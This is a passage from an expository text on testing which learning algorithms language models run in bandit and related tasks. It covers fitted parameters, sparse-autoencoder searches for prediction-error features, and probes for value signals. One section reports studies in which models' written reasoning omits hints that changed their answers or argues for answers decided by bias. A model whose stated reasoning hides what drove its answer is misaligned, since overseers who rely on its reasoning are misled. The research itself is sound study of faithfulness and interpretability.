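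A test result may also hold for only one version of the prompt. In another of Horowitz and Plonsky's games, the safe option again paid 0, and the risky one usually lost 1 but sometimes won 10. They gave GPT-4o mini the game history either as a running chat or as a full list repeated in every prompt. With the list, a strategy of picking whichever option did better in the last round matched 76% of the model's choices, and a strategy of staying after a win and otherwise switching matched 44%. In the chat format, they matched 56% and 92%. Both formats gave the same information, but a researcher who used only one would have identified a different strategy depending on which it was.

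Familiar tasks raise a similar difficulty. For example, newer language models probably had descriptions of the two-step task in their training data. New cover stories and unusual payouts reduce this risk, and researchers can check whether the results rule out the same algorithms under each wording.

If an edited history contains choices that a language model would never have made, the model may treat them as someone else's. This could distort the results, because Claude's fitted learning rates changed when the prompt attributed some plays to another player. Before relying on edited histories, a researcher could give the model its own unedited record from an earlier game, then one with invented but equally plausible choices, and check that a single reward carries the same weight in both.

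## Whether a model's own account of its strategy can decide

A language model can also describe its strategy, for example by writing that it keeps a value for each machine and corrects that value after every reward. How much evidence such a description provides depends partly on when the model writes it. Reasoning written before a choice becomes part of the model's input for that choice, so it can be part of the computation. A report that researchers request afterwards can't have influenced the choice, and the model may base it on the choice history still in the prompt. In that case, the report would be little more than the model's own attempt to fit a strategy to choices that researchers can also see.

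### Reasoning before the choice

A language model that replies with a single letter can make only as many sequential updates as its layers allow. Written reasoning removes this limit. After play 1 of the worked run, the model could write that F is worth 0.65, read that number back, and write 0.455 after the loss on play 2. The text would then show the stored value and its correction. If the model instead wrote that F won two of three plays and compared this average with J's, the text would suggest that it was counting.

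But the model produces its final letter from the whole prompt, including the original record of plays, so it can ignore the numbers it wrote. To find out whether it does, researchers can change one of those numbers and let the model continue from there. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and found that the models sometimes relied on it heavily and sometimes hardly at all, depending on the task.

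Accurate predictions don't show that a model's stated reasoning is right either. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to write out reasoning and then predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles. They propose treating the reasoning as a verbal account of how people decide. The model's average squared error was 0.0148, against 0.0144 and 0.0155 for two versions trained to predict directly, and the differences were not significant. The reasoning did change sensibly when the researchers replaced the human data with choices from a simulated player that maximizes expected value. But the models that wrote no reasoning predicted people about as well, so good predictions don't make the explanations credible.

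### One network, two sets of parameters

The most direct evidence on how reasoning affects fitted parameters comes from *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. The task has four buttons, each of which shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased button. Presses earn nothing, so the researchers can separate how well a player gathers evidence from how well the player uses that evidence.

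The best possible player names the right button in 68% of games. The 46 people who completed the study did so in about 61%, roughly the same as the best language model. Eight language models played at both low and high reasoning effort. At high effort, their success rate rose by an average of 40 points from the shortest games to the longest, close to the best possible player's 42. Among models limited to a single token, only GPT-4.1 mini improved by more than 5 points.

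Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model with four main variables. *Memory* describes how a running score for each button changes as evidence comes in:

$$h_t = (1-\beta)\,h_{t-1} + \Delta h_t$$

Here $\Delta h_t$ is the evidence from the latest press. All evidence counts equally when $\beta = 0$. A positive $\beta$ gives older evidence less weight, much as the delta rule discounts old rewards, and a negative $\beta$ gives early evidence the most weight. *Strategy* works like an inverse temperature, with separate values for the presses and the final answer. *Choice bias* is a preference for certain letters regardless of the evidence, and *occlusion awareness* is the tendency to avoid unavailable buttons.

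In most of the models, more reasoning moved memory closer to zero and made the final answer follow the evidence more consistently. It also reduced the letter biases and the number of unavailable buttons chosen. Presses improved much less than final answers. Averaged over the eight models, losses from poor presses fell by 3.0 percentage points and losses from poor final answers by 10.9. The amount of text probably doesn't explain this difference, because at high effort OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per press and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

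The weights are the same at both settings, so the fitted memory parameter describes the network together with how it is used, not the network alone. The rates Wang and colleagues fitted to one-token replies therefore may not hold when the same language models reason first. A realist can reply that the network runs one algorithm when it answers quickly and another when it reasons first. That is possible, but the realist then has to say which setting a claim about "the model" refers to.

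Guiomar and colleagues also print what gpt-oss-20b wrote before its final answer in one 15-round game, so its words can be compared more closely with the fit. The table gives the evidence from that game. Relative to the other buttons, a red result makes a button 1.8 times as likely to be the biased one, and a green result makes it one fifth as likely.

| Button | Presses | Red | Share red | Probability of being biased, by Bayes's rule |
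|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

At low effort the model wrote, "We saw C twice both RED. So C likely biased," and answered C. C had come up red in the first two rounds, and the model mentioned none of the five later presses of C. The fit for low effort is stubborn, so both the model's explanation and the fitted parameter indicate that early evidence had too much influence.

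At high effort the language model listed all 15 rounds, counted the reds for each button, compared the shares and correctly answered A. The fit's memory parameter is near zero, so it also describes a player that uses all the evidence. But the fitted model updates a running score after each press, while the written reasoning counts over the whole list at the end.

The two procedures would give different answers in some games. Suppose button A had shown red on both of its presses and button C on seven of eight. A has the higher share of reds, 100% against 87.5%, but by Bayes's rule C is almost four times as likely to be the biased button. Presenting gpt-oss-20b with such records would show whether it follows the rule it wrote down.

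The longer text also contains a calculation that didn't decide the answer. The model calculated how often a fair button would do at least as well as A and C did, and got 0.31 and 0.28 (the second figure should be 0.23). By this measure, C's reds are harder to attribute to chance, which favors C, but the model answered A. A reader who treated every written step as part of the algorithm would get this game wrong.

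### How often reasoning omits what mattered

Researchers can measure omissions in a model's reasoning by adding something to a prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favors a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

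Omission seems much rarer when nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is larger than Y and separately whether Y is larger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a preference for "yes" or "no" decided the answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

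These figures come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may differ. The two rates measure different things, so neither is a general error rate for written reasoning. In a bandit, the equivalent of a planted hint would be the order in which the prompt lists the machines, or a line claiming that a friend prefers machine F. If changing the order or adding the line alters the model's choices but its reasoning discusses only rewards, the reasoning is incomplete.

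### Strategies stated as probabilities

Softmax describes a player that chooses at random with certain probabilities. A language model can state such a strategy, for example to play F with probability 3/4 and J otherwise, but may not be able to carry it out. Foster (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Mix?* with six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Foster first gave the models a version of matching pennies, in which the Row player wins more when the two players' choices match and the Column player wins more when they differ. He raised Row's prize for the match where Row plays Top. In equilibrium, Row should still play Top half the time, because Row's mix has to keep Column indifferent between its two choices and Column's prizes haven't changed. But when the raised prize was at its largest, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies after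 reasoning, as 96% of people did in an earlier experiment.

Foster also read a random sample of 68 replies. In 48 of them, including all those from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the model worked out the correct equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. A reader who stopped at the equilibrium would expect the model to choose at random, because its actual choice appears only at the end of the text.

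The second task removed the opponent and the prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 3/4, and the other letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 reasoned and then chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies. Haiku and Gemini also always chose it, and Luna did otherwise in 6 of 960 replies. An inverse temperature fitted to such choices would not reflect the stated odds. In a bandit, a model could write a sensible plan to try J occasionally and still never choose it.

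The problem changed when the models could see their earlier choices, as they can in a bandit prompt. When asked to choose a letter one third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 runs of ten decisions. Independent random choices would do this in about 12 runs. Gemma 4 was apparently filling a quota, so its choice frequencies came close to the stated probabilities, but each choice depended on the previous ones. In a softmax model, earlier choices affect later ones only through the values, and a fit that ignores any other dependence would be wrong about the sequence.

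With a tool that returns a random number, Gemma 4's average error fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.9, and Haiku's from 16.8 to 2.1. The written strategy is much easier to trust when the model uses the tool, because the transcript contains both the random number and the rule for using it, and anyone can check that the choice follows from them.

### Reports of hidden weights

*Self-Interpretability*, by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), is the strongest case for asking a model about its choices separately from having it make them. They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that the models couldn't have known about beforehand. For each of 100 characters, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos, and his weights set how much he cared about ceiling height or floor area. They trained the models on 50 choices per character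 without ever showing them the weights.

After training, each model made 50 new choices per character. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these choices, which has the same form as softmax with a weighted sum of attributes in place of a learned value. Its weights are fitted parameters, as a learning rate is. In separate prompts that contained none of its earlier choices, each model then reported how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training on choices, the models' reports correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

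A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest found in studies of people, about 0.80. The training also raised the correlations for characters whose preferences the researchers had never instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

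Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the model both to choose like Macbeth and to describe his tastes correctly, without any connection between the two when the model gives its report. I think the use of characters makes this more plausible, because the model may be reporting what it has learned about Macbeth rather than about its own decisions.

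Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this question across the research on introspection and set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on something inside the model that the prompt alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent its internal states as internal states, not just use them. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls on the first condition, but the reports may still come from the model's stored knowledge about itself.

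Singh and colleagues retested other studies and found simpler explanations for their results. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a language model's internal activity and found that the model could learn the grouping from examples. A simple classifier given only the input did as well or better. In another, models had detected when researchers added a concept to their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Llama-3.1-70B often reported these as interventions on its internal activity, and it performed near chance when given both explanations to choose from. It seems to have detected that something was unusual but not its source.

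The same control would be useful in a bandit task. If a language model says that it relies heavily on the latest reward, researchers could give its choice history to a different language model and ask it to describe the player. If that description is as accurate as the model's own account, the account probably contains no information beyond what is already in the choices.

### Comparing words with fitted learning rates

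Agreement between a model's explanation and a fitted parameter is most informative when the model could easily have explained itself differently. A small example is gpt-oss-20b, whose stubborn fit and remark about C's first two reds together make it more likely that early evidence decided that answer. They don't show whether the network kept a running score, because a model that recounted the list and gave early rounds more weight could have written the same remark.

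A disagreement between a model's account and the fit is useful if researchers can test it. Suppose a language model writes that F has paid on two of four plays and J on nine of twenty, so it will play F. If F's four rewards were 1, 1, 0, 0, the delta rule with the model's fitted learning rate of 0.3 values F at 0.37. If the rule values J at 0.45, it favors J. If the model chooses F on records like this one, the written averages describe its behavior better than the fit does. If it chooses J, the averages don't determine its choice. When the account and the fit describe different steps but predict the same choices, researchers can still edit the written numbers and see whether the choice changes. This requires the model's full reasoning, and commercial providers often return only a summary.

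Schubert, Hayes, Wang and their colleagues fitted their learning models to choices alone. The closest comparisons between language models' choices and their accounts of them come from tasks other than bandits, namely the button game and the reports of hidden weights. Plunkett and colleagues' method would carry over to bandits fairly easily. Researchers could train copies of a language model on the choices of simulated delta-rule players with different learning rates, ask each copy how far a single reward moves its estimate, and compare the answer with the learning rate fitted to that copy's choices.

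Even a high correlation wouldn't show whether a copy uses the running value or the weighted sum, since training on the simulated players' choices can't determine which procedure it ends up using. Researchers also couldn't train the copies to report the procedure correctly, because they wouldn't know which report was correct.

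## Searching inside language models for values and prediction errors

The running value and the weighted sum lead to the same choices, but only the running value requires computing a prediction error. Researchers who can see a network's internal activity can therefore look for that error directly. If they find a signal that rises when outcomes are better than expected and falls when they are worse, they can change it and see whether the network's choices change.

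The fullest attempt so far is *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, by Can Demircan, Tankred Saanum and colleagues. They looked for values and prediction errors inside Meta's Llama 3 70B while it played for points.

### From a fitted learner to a feature

The search has four steps:

1. Let the language model play, and fit a learning model to its choices.
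2. Run the fitted learner through the same games to calculate its value and its prediction error at every step.
3. Record the language model's internal activity at each step, and look for parts of it that rise and fall with those numbers.
4. Change these parts and measure the effect on the choices.

Llama 3 70B has 80 blocks of layers. After each block, the model's activity at a given token is a list of 8,192 numbers called the residual stream, which later blocks read and add to. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated things, so an error signal spread over hundreds of them would be easy to miss.

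A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses such a list as features that are easier to interpret. One half calculates the features from the 8,192 numbers and sets any negative ones to zero. The other half rebuilds the original list from the features. Training minimizes

$$\|h - \tilde{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1^2$$

where $h$ is the original list, $\tilde{h}$ the rebuilt one, $z$ the features and $\lambda$ a small constant. The second term penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each step with few of them. Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each block and each task. In the two-step game each one had room for 16,384 features but used only a few dozen.

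Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that the features sparse autoencoders find are often noisy, tied to single tokens or very local. The search could therefore miss a value that builds up over a whole game, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that a model has no values.

### Llama 3 in a two-step game

In the game, Llama chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, chose left or right again and received points. The same choices always led to the same fruit and the same points. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes. A random program made the choices in the first 7 episodes of each run to give Llama some experience to learn from. Llama then scored well above chance and often found the best path, while the smaller 8B version stayed near chance.

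Demircan and colleagues fitted three learners to the choices. The first, Q-learning, keeps a value for each action in each situation and corrects it by the temporal-difference error. It values the next situation by the best action there, and its weight on later points, $\gamma$, was 0.99. The second, a "myopic" learner, sets $\gamma$ to 0 and so considers only immediate reward. The third repeats whatever it has often done in the same situation.

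Q-learning had a negative log-likelihood of 2729 and the myopic learner 2864. The repetition model had 5745, which is worse than guessing. The version of the paper published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, adds a test across runs, in which Q-learning's advantage over the myopic learner was significant ($t(99) = -3.40$, $p = 0.001$) but averaged only 1.35 nats per run. If the per-run advantage followed a bell curve, the myopic learner would have fitted better in about a third of runs.

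They then looked for features that followed Q-learning's prediction errors. The best match, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58. In two other versions of the game, the points or the routes changed partway through, and this feature's activation jumped when Llama received unexpected points or landed on an unexpected fruit.

Demircan and colleagues replaced Llama's activity in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, setting this one feature to zero. Llama earned less, and its choices became less like a Q-learner's. Zeroing the feature in the same block that correlated least with the error did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the error feature by −10 also weakened the match between the features that emerged afterwards and the learner's values and errors.

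These results go well beyond a behavioral fit, because the error feature was measured inside the network and changing it changes the network's behavior. Demircan and colleagues conclude that language models implement temporal-difference learning, a conclusion that depends on two further inferences, one from the Q-learning fit and one from the feature's correlation with the error.

### What the Q-learning fit excludes

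The first choice in each episode never earned points by itself, so a myopic learner values left and right equally there and guesses. The episode ends after the second choice, so the myopic learner and the Q-learner behave the same way there. If both learners use the same inverse temperature, Q-learning's entire advantage of 135 nats therefore comes from the first choices. That averages 0.045 nats for each of the 3,000 first choices, which raises the typical probability of the observed choice from 0.50 to about 0.52.

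Llama's first choices clearly depended on the points that came later, or it would not have found the best path. Any learner that connects the first choice to those points could beat the myopic learner. Planning was easy because the routes never varied, but Demircan and colleagues did not fit a planner.

A planner and a Q-learner also differ in how fast they learn. Suppose one path gives 9 points, all values start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1, the rate Demircan and colleagues used. The table shows the value of the first choice on that path.

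| Visits to the path | Second choice | First choice, Q-learning | First choice, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.25 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 5.86 | 2.35 | 5.80 |

In Q-learning, the points affect the value of the first choice only through the value of the second, so the model learns the first choice's value late. If Llama settled on the best first choice quickly, the planner would probably fit its choices better than Q-learning. Demircan and colleagues used a variant that averages the error over the last four steps, which changes these numbers, but the comparison is still needed.

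The two versions of their task that change partway through would be a better test. When the routes swap, a planner should change its first choice after seeing the new routes, while a Q-learner can't change its choice until its stored values have updated enough.

The ICLR version does add one rival model, suggested by a reviewer. This "look-up" model finds the episode that earned the most points and, in each situation, favors the action taken in that episode. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better. That rules out a fairly crude use of memory, but not a model that averages the points earned after each first choice without computing temporal-difference errors.

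### Other signals that would match the error

The autoencoders for this game used perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 features across the 80 blocks, and Demircan and colleagues picked the best match. Picking the best of so many features inflates the correlation, but not enough to explain the one they found. With 2,000 unrelated features and 6,000 independent steps, the best correlation would typically be about 0.05. Even if each run counted as a single observation, it would be about 0.35.

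The larger problem is that several other quantities rise and fall with the prediction error. For example, a player who has learned that one choice gives 9 points and another gives none might encounter four equally common events.

| Event | Reward | Prediction error | Surprise (size of the error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points, as expected | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| No points, as expected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 points instead of none | 9 | +9 | 9 |
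| No points instead of 9 | 0 | −9 | 9 |

The correlation between reward and prediction error across these events is 0.71, so a feature that registers only the latest points, with no expectation involved, would match the error better than the feature in block 34 did. Surprise has a correlation of 0 with the error here because good and bad surprises are equally common. But early in a real game, if values start at 0 and points are never negative, nearly every error is positive, and surprise and error are almost the same. The errors also shrink as the player learns, so a feature that tracks how new the situation is would match them too.

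The feature's jump when routes change suggests that it doesn't register only points, since landing on an unexpected fruit brings none. But surprise could also explain the jump. An unexpected landing on the worse fruit would distinguish prediction error from surprise, because the error is negative while surprise is high. An autoencoder's features can't go below zero, so a single feature can signal a negative error only by falling below its usual level, much as dopamine neurons fire below their resting rate when expected juice doesn't come. A researcher could check for that dip, or for a second feature that responds only to bad surprises.

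Demircan and colleagues also chose to average the error over four steps, partly because this matched Llama's internal activity well. Choosing the window this way somewhat raises the correlation between the error and the features, so the 0.58 would be more convincing if they had chosen the window on half of the runs and measured the correlation on the other half.

The control, which zeroes the feature least correlated with the error, shows that replacing the activity with a reconstruction doesn't by itself hurt Llama's performance. But the control is weak because that feature may rarely be active, and zeroing a rarely active feature changes little whatever it represents. A stronger control would zero a feature that is just as active as the error feature and tracks the latest points or surprise. If that hurt performance as much, we could conclude little about prediction errors from the intervention.

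The ICLR version also repeats most analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither played the two-step game as well as Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less accurately, yet their features matched the prediction errors about as closely as Llama's did. Demircan and colleagues correctly count the correlations as a replication. But the result also means that a language model can have an error-like feature without playing much like a Q-learner, which weakens the inference that such a feature drives the choices. The researchers report no interventions on these two models.

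### A grid and a graph

In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of other learners instead of choosing for itself. It read transcripts of 50 Q-learning programs that learned to reach a goal in a 5 × 5 grid, losing a point for each move that didn't reach it, and predicted each program's next move. The prediction errors in this task come from programs that actually run Q-learning, so there is no doubt about what a matching feature should look like.

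Llama predicted the moves better when the transcript showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. Removing the rewards changed the probability that Llama gave to the right move by at most about 7 percentage points, and only late in the game. The features matched the values of the program that produced the transcript better than they matched the values of a Q-learner trained on random rewards. Zeroing four features from different blocks, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the error, clearly worsened the predictions, while zeroing four uncorrelated features hardly affected them.

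But a network that predicts a Q-learner's moves might represent the learner's prediction errors to predict those moves, just as Centaur can predict people without learning as they do. So the grid is good evidence that Llama can represent such errors, but weaker evidence that it uses them to learn from its own rewards.

A variant in the ICLR version used a 7 × 7 grid and a new starting square in every episode. The look-up player predicted the moves at about chance level, while Llama still learned to predict them. Demircan and colleagues take this as evidence that Llama "is indeed doing TD learning". However, the prompt gives the coordinates of every square the program visits. Once the goal has appeared in the transcript, a predictor can find a sensible move from a new starting square by comparing the goal's coordinates with the current ones, without storing a value for any square.

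The third task had no rewards. Llama read a list of 401 words, such as "cake, horse, gift, horse", and predicted each next word. A random walk through a hidden network of words produced the list. The network had three groups of five words, and each word had four neighbors, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. Llama averaged 24.3%.

Temporal-difference learning also applies to such a walk. For every pair of nodes, a learner can estimate how often the walk will soon visit the second after being at the first. This table of estimates is the successor representation, and the learner's errors have the same form as before, with a visit in place of a reward. The rival learner counts how often each node follows each other node, and its error signal is surprise, or how improbable the latest step was given those counts.

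| Signal | Correlation with the best features |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Table of counted steps | 0.49 |
| Temporal-difference error | 0.60 |
| Surprise | 0.18 |

The gap between 0.60 and 0.18 is large enough to reject the idea that the features track this surprise signal. The best of a few dozen unrelated features would reach roughly 0.1 in 400 observations, which is not far below 0.18. Demircan and colleagues compare the temporal-difference error with surprise only in this task, and the comparison would have been useful in the two-step game as well.

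However, the temporal-difference error has an advantage in this comparison. The error for each node includes a 1 whenever the walk is at that node, and the learned estimates cancel this 1 only gradually. A feature that merely identifies the current word would therefore match the error, especially early in the list, and language models certainly have such features.

Zeroing the best-matching feature, in block 64, lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Guessing among the 15 words would be right 6.7% of the time, so zeroing this feature removed about 30% of Llama's advantage over guessing. Demircan and colleagues describe control interventions for the other two tasks but not this one, so the drop could have come from losing information about the current word. The match between later features and the prediction error recovered within a few blocks, but the match with the successor representation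 remained weaker.

In the same task, from about block 20, a simple classifier could identify from Llama's activity which nodes connect one group to another, although predicting the next word doesn't require this information. If a network represents facts it doesn't need for its task, finding a variable inside it does not show that the variable contributes to the choice.

### Values that are not option values

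Other researchers have since reported value and error signals in language models, but they define value differently. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define value as the chance that the model's current attempt at a problem will end in a correct answer. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict this chance from the model's internal activations, then removed the inputs that the probe hardly used. Fewer than 1% of the activations were enough, and they call these value neurons. To estimate errors, they restarted the model many times from the end of each paragraph of an attempt and measured how much the paragraph had changed the chance of success. They then trained a second probe to predict that change, and they call the activations it relied on dopamine neurons.

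Xu and colleagues used better controls for their intervention. They zeroed 1% of the activity in one layer of a Qwen model and tested it on mathematics problems, which it normally gets right 75.2% of the time. Averaged over four layers, accuracy changed as follows:

| What they set to zero | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| The same number at random | 74.6% |
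| Neurons that a probe for the next token relies on | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |

The neurons in the third row serve as the kind of control that was missing from the two-step game, because the same procedure selected them for a different purpose. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons reduced accuracy on mathematics from 75.2% to 37.0% but barely changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall.

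Even so, the effect is suspiciously large. In another layer, accuracy fell to 1.2%. A model that lost only its estimate of how well it was doing should presumably still solve most problems. Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and mention that the selected neurons may overlap with those whose activity is unusually large, and a network might need those neurons for almost everything.

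Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used a setting closer to learning from reward. In 300 conversations, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part. Jiang and colleagues gave the conversations to Qwen3-8B and found the first paragraph in which the player already knew the rule. They averaged Qwen's activity after the paragraph satisfied the rule and subtracted the average from before. They call the resulting direction in the activity the value axis.

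The "after" words always come later in the paragraph than the "before" words, so the axis could partly reflect position. The axis also separates the two for new rules, but this doesn't remove the concern because the words differ in position there too. Results on other tasks suggest that position is unlikely to be the full explanation. When Qwen solved mathematics problems, its activity moved down the axis just before it changed its approach, and was higher on the axis when Qwen judged its answer correct.

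Jiang and colleagues also moved the activity along the axis by different amounts in both directions. Higher settings made Qwen less likely to change its approach and more likely to answer yes when asked whether its answer was correct. When they asked whether it was *incorrect*, the effect reversed, so the axis doesn't simply represent a tendency to say yes. Graded changes in both directions are harder to explain as general damage to the model than a drop in performance after zeroing.

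The result most relevant to bandits, though, is in a footnote: Qwen did not pick an option more often when Jiang and colleagues raised its value in a list that the user had given. They think the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than how desirable an option is. In the delta rule, raising an option's value must make it more likely to be chosen, so this axis is not the $V$ of a fitted learning model.

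### An error signal that can be edited but has no effect by itself

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for a prediction error in language use. English speakers can say "gave the child the ball" or "gave the ball to the child", and each verb is typically used more in one form than the other. People and language models tend to reuse the form they have just read. This tendency is stronger when that form was unexpected for the verb, as it would be in a learner driven by prediction errors.

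For a verb that takes the "to" form with probability $b$, the prediction error is $b - 1$ after a sentence that uses that form and $b$ after one that doesn't. When $b = 0.2$, these errors are −0.8 and 0.2, so the unexpected "to" form should have the larger effect on the next sentence.

Zhou and colleagues recorded Llama 2's activity at the verb after it had read several sentences of one form, then added the average to its processing of a new sentence with no earlier text. This made the model favor the form of the original sentences, at least when they used middle or late layers. They could also find the verb's preference in the added activity and set it to any value. When they swapped the preferences, so that 0.2 became 0.8, the relation between a verb's preference and the model's choice of form reversed.

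The researchers did the same with the error. From layer 15 on, changing the sign or size of the error in the activity shifted the model's preference in the direction and order that error-driven learning predicts. But the error's natural variation didn't drive the choice. With unedited activity, forms that were unexpected for the verb had no larger effect than expected ones, although they do when Llama 2 reads the sentences normally.

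This result covers activity from only one position in the sentence, and the computation that uses the error may take place elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues warn that the form of the earlier sentences largely determines their error signal. If preferences vary between verbs with a standard deviation of 0.15, the form alone correlates with the error at −0.96. Editing the error then mostly edits the form, just as editing a supposed prediction error in a bandit might mostly change the reward.

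### Which internal evidence counts most

A correlation is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because reward, surprise and novelty can all produce one. Decoding, in which a trained readout recovers the variable from many activations at once, is only slightly stronger. The value can be calculated from the whole choice history in the prompt, so a flexible readout may do part of that calculation itself. Networks can also contain decodable values that they don't use as values.

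Ablation, such as zeroing a feature, is better because it shows that the choices depend on something in the removed part. But most theories predict that performance will drop after ablation. The delta rule predicts something more specific. In the worked run, machine F was valued at 0.65 before play 2 and then paid nothing. A learner whose prediction error is missing on this play keeps valuing F at 0.65, so it is more likely to choose F than it should be.

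The strongest evidence is an intervention that, applied at different strengths, changes the choice as the rule predicts. The table shows the delta rule applied to play 2, with a learning rate of 0.3, an inverse temperature of 5, and machine J worth 0.5.

| Prediction error after the edit | New value of F | Probability of choosing F next |
|---|---|---|
| −1.30 (doubled) | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| −0.65 (unedited) | 0.455 | 0.44 |
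| 0 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| +0.35 (as after a win) | 0.755 | 0.78 |

Because a feature has no natural scale, researchers would have to calibrate it with one edit and then predict the effects of the others. They would also have to repeat the edit on the line for play 2 every time the model processes the prompt again. The effect should then fade by 30% with each further play of F, and the value of J should not change. If researchers ask the model what F paid on play 2, it should still answer correctly. This question distinguishes an edit to the prediction error from an edit to the reward, because a model with an edited reward would probably misreport the payout.

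As the verb study shows, such edits can change a model's output even when the edited signal normally has no effect. Researchers would also need to check that the feature's natural variation predicts the choices, and that blocking the feature removes the influence of the latest reward. If a feature passed all these tests, that would be evidence against the weighted sum, which has no prediction error to edit. But a network could still calculate the value by a weighted sum, subtract it from the latest reward, and use the difference only to decide when to explore. In that case, editing the error should change how often the model tries J, but the change shouldn't fade with each further play of F, as it would under the table's rule.

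None of these studies ran this test on a bandit. Llama 2 would be a good first subject because it is open and shows the asymmetry between good and bad surprises. If the asymmetry arises where the network applies the error, edits that add positive and negative errors of the same size should change an option's value by different amounts. With the learning rates Schubert and colleagues fitted to Claude-1.2, 0.86 for positive errors and 0.08 for negative ones, an error of 0.5 would raise the value by 0.43, and an error of −0.5 would lower it by 0.04.

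## Testing the inference on small networks that can be taken apart

An edited prediction error in Llama 2 would be easier to interpret if researchers knew beforehand which algorithm Llama 2 runs on a bandit. With small networks they can come much closer to knowing, because they choose the training data and can inspect every weight. This allows a direct test of the inference from fit to algorithm:

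1. Train a transformer on the choices of a learner with a known algorithm, such as a simulated delta-rule player.
2. Give the transformer's own choices to a modeler who doesn't know how the researchers trained it. The modeler fits learning models and says which algorithm the network runs.
3. Open the network and check the answer.

No published study appears to combine the three steps. Researchers have trained networks to imitate learners and, in separate studies, worked out what a trained network computes. One study compared a network's outputs with those of four candidate algorithms before tracing its circuits.

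### Copying a learner's choices

The third step is still necessary because a network trained on a delta-rule player's choices in the first step may not run the delta rule. Training compares only choices, and the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the player's, however the network computes them. The weighted sum over the prompt matches them exactly, so the loss does not favor a running value.

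A network can also do well without doing the whole calculation. With a learning rate of 0.3, everything older than the last ten plays of a machine has a combined weight of 0.028. At an inverse temperature of 5, a student that always used 0.5 for that older part would lose at most about 0.0025 nats per choice. Training may never remove such a small error, and a modeler would still estimate a learning rate of about 0.3.

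Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, showed that this kind of imitation can work well. They ran reinforcement learning programs on many tasks, saved each program's learning history, and trained a transformer to predict every action from the actions and rewards before it. With its weights fixed, the transformer then improved by trial and error on new tasks. In a bandit with ten machines, it was trained to imitate UCB (upper confidence bound), a rule that adds a bonus to each machine's average payout and shrinks the bonus as the player tries that machine. Rewards came mostly from odd-numbered machines during training and from even-numbered ones in the test, but the transformer still learned. A control trained only on expert play did poorly.

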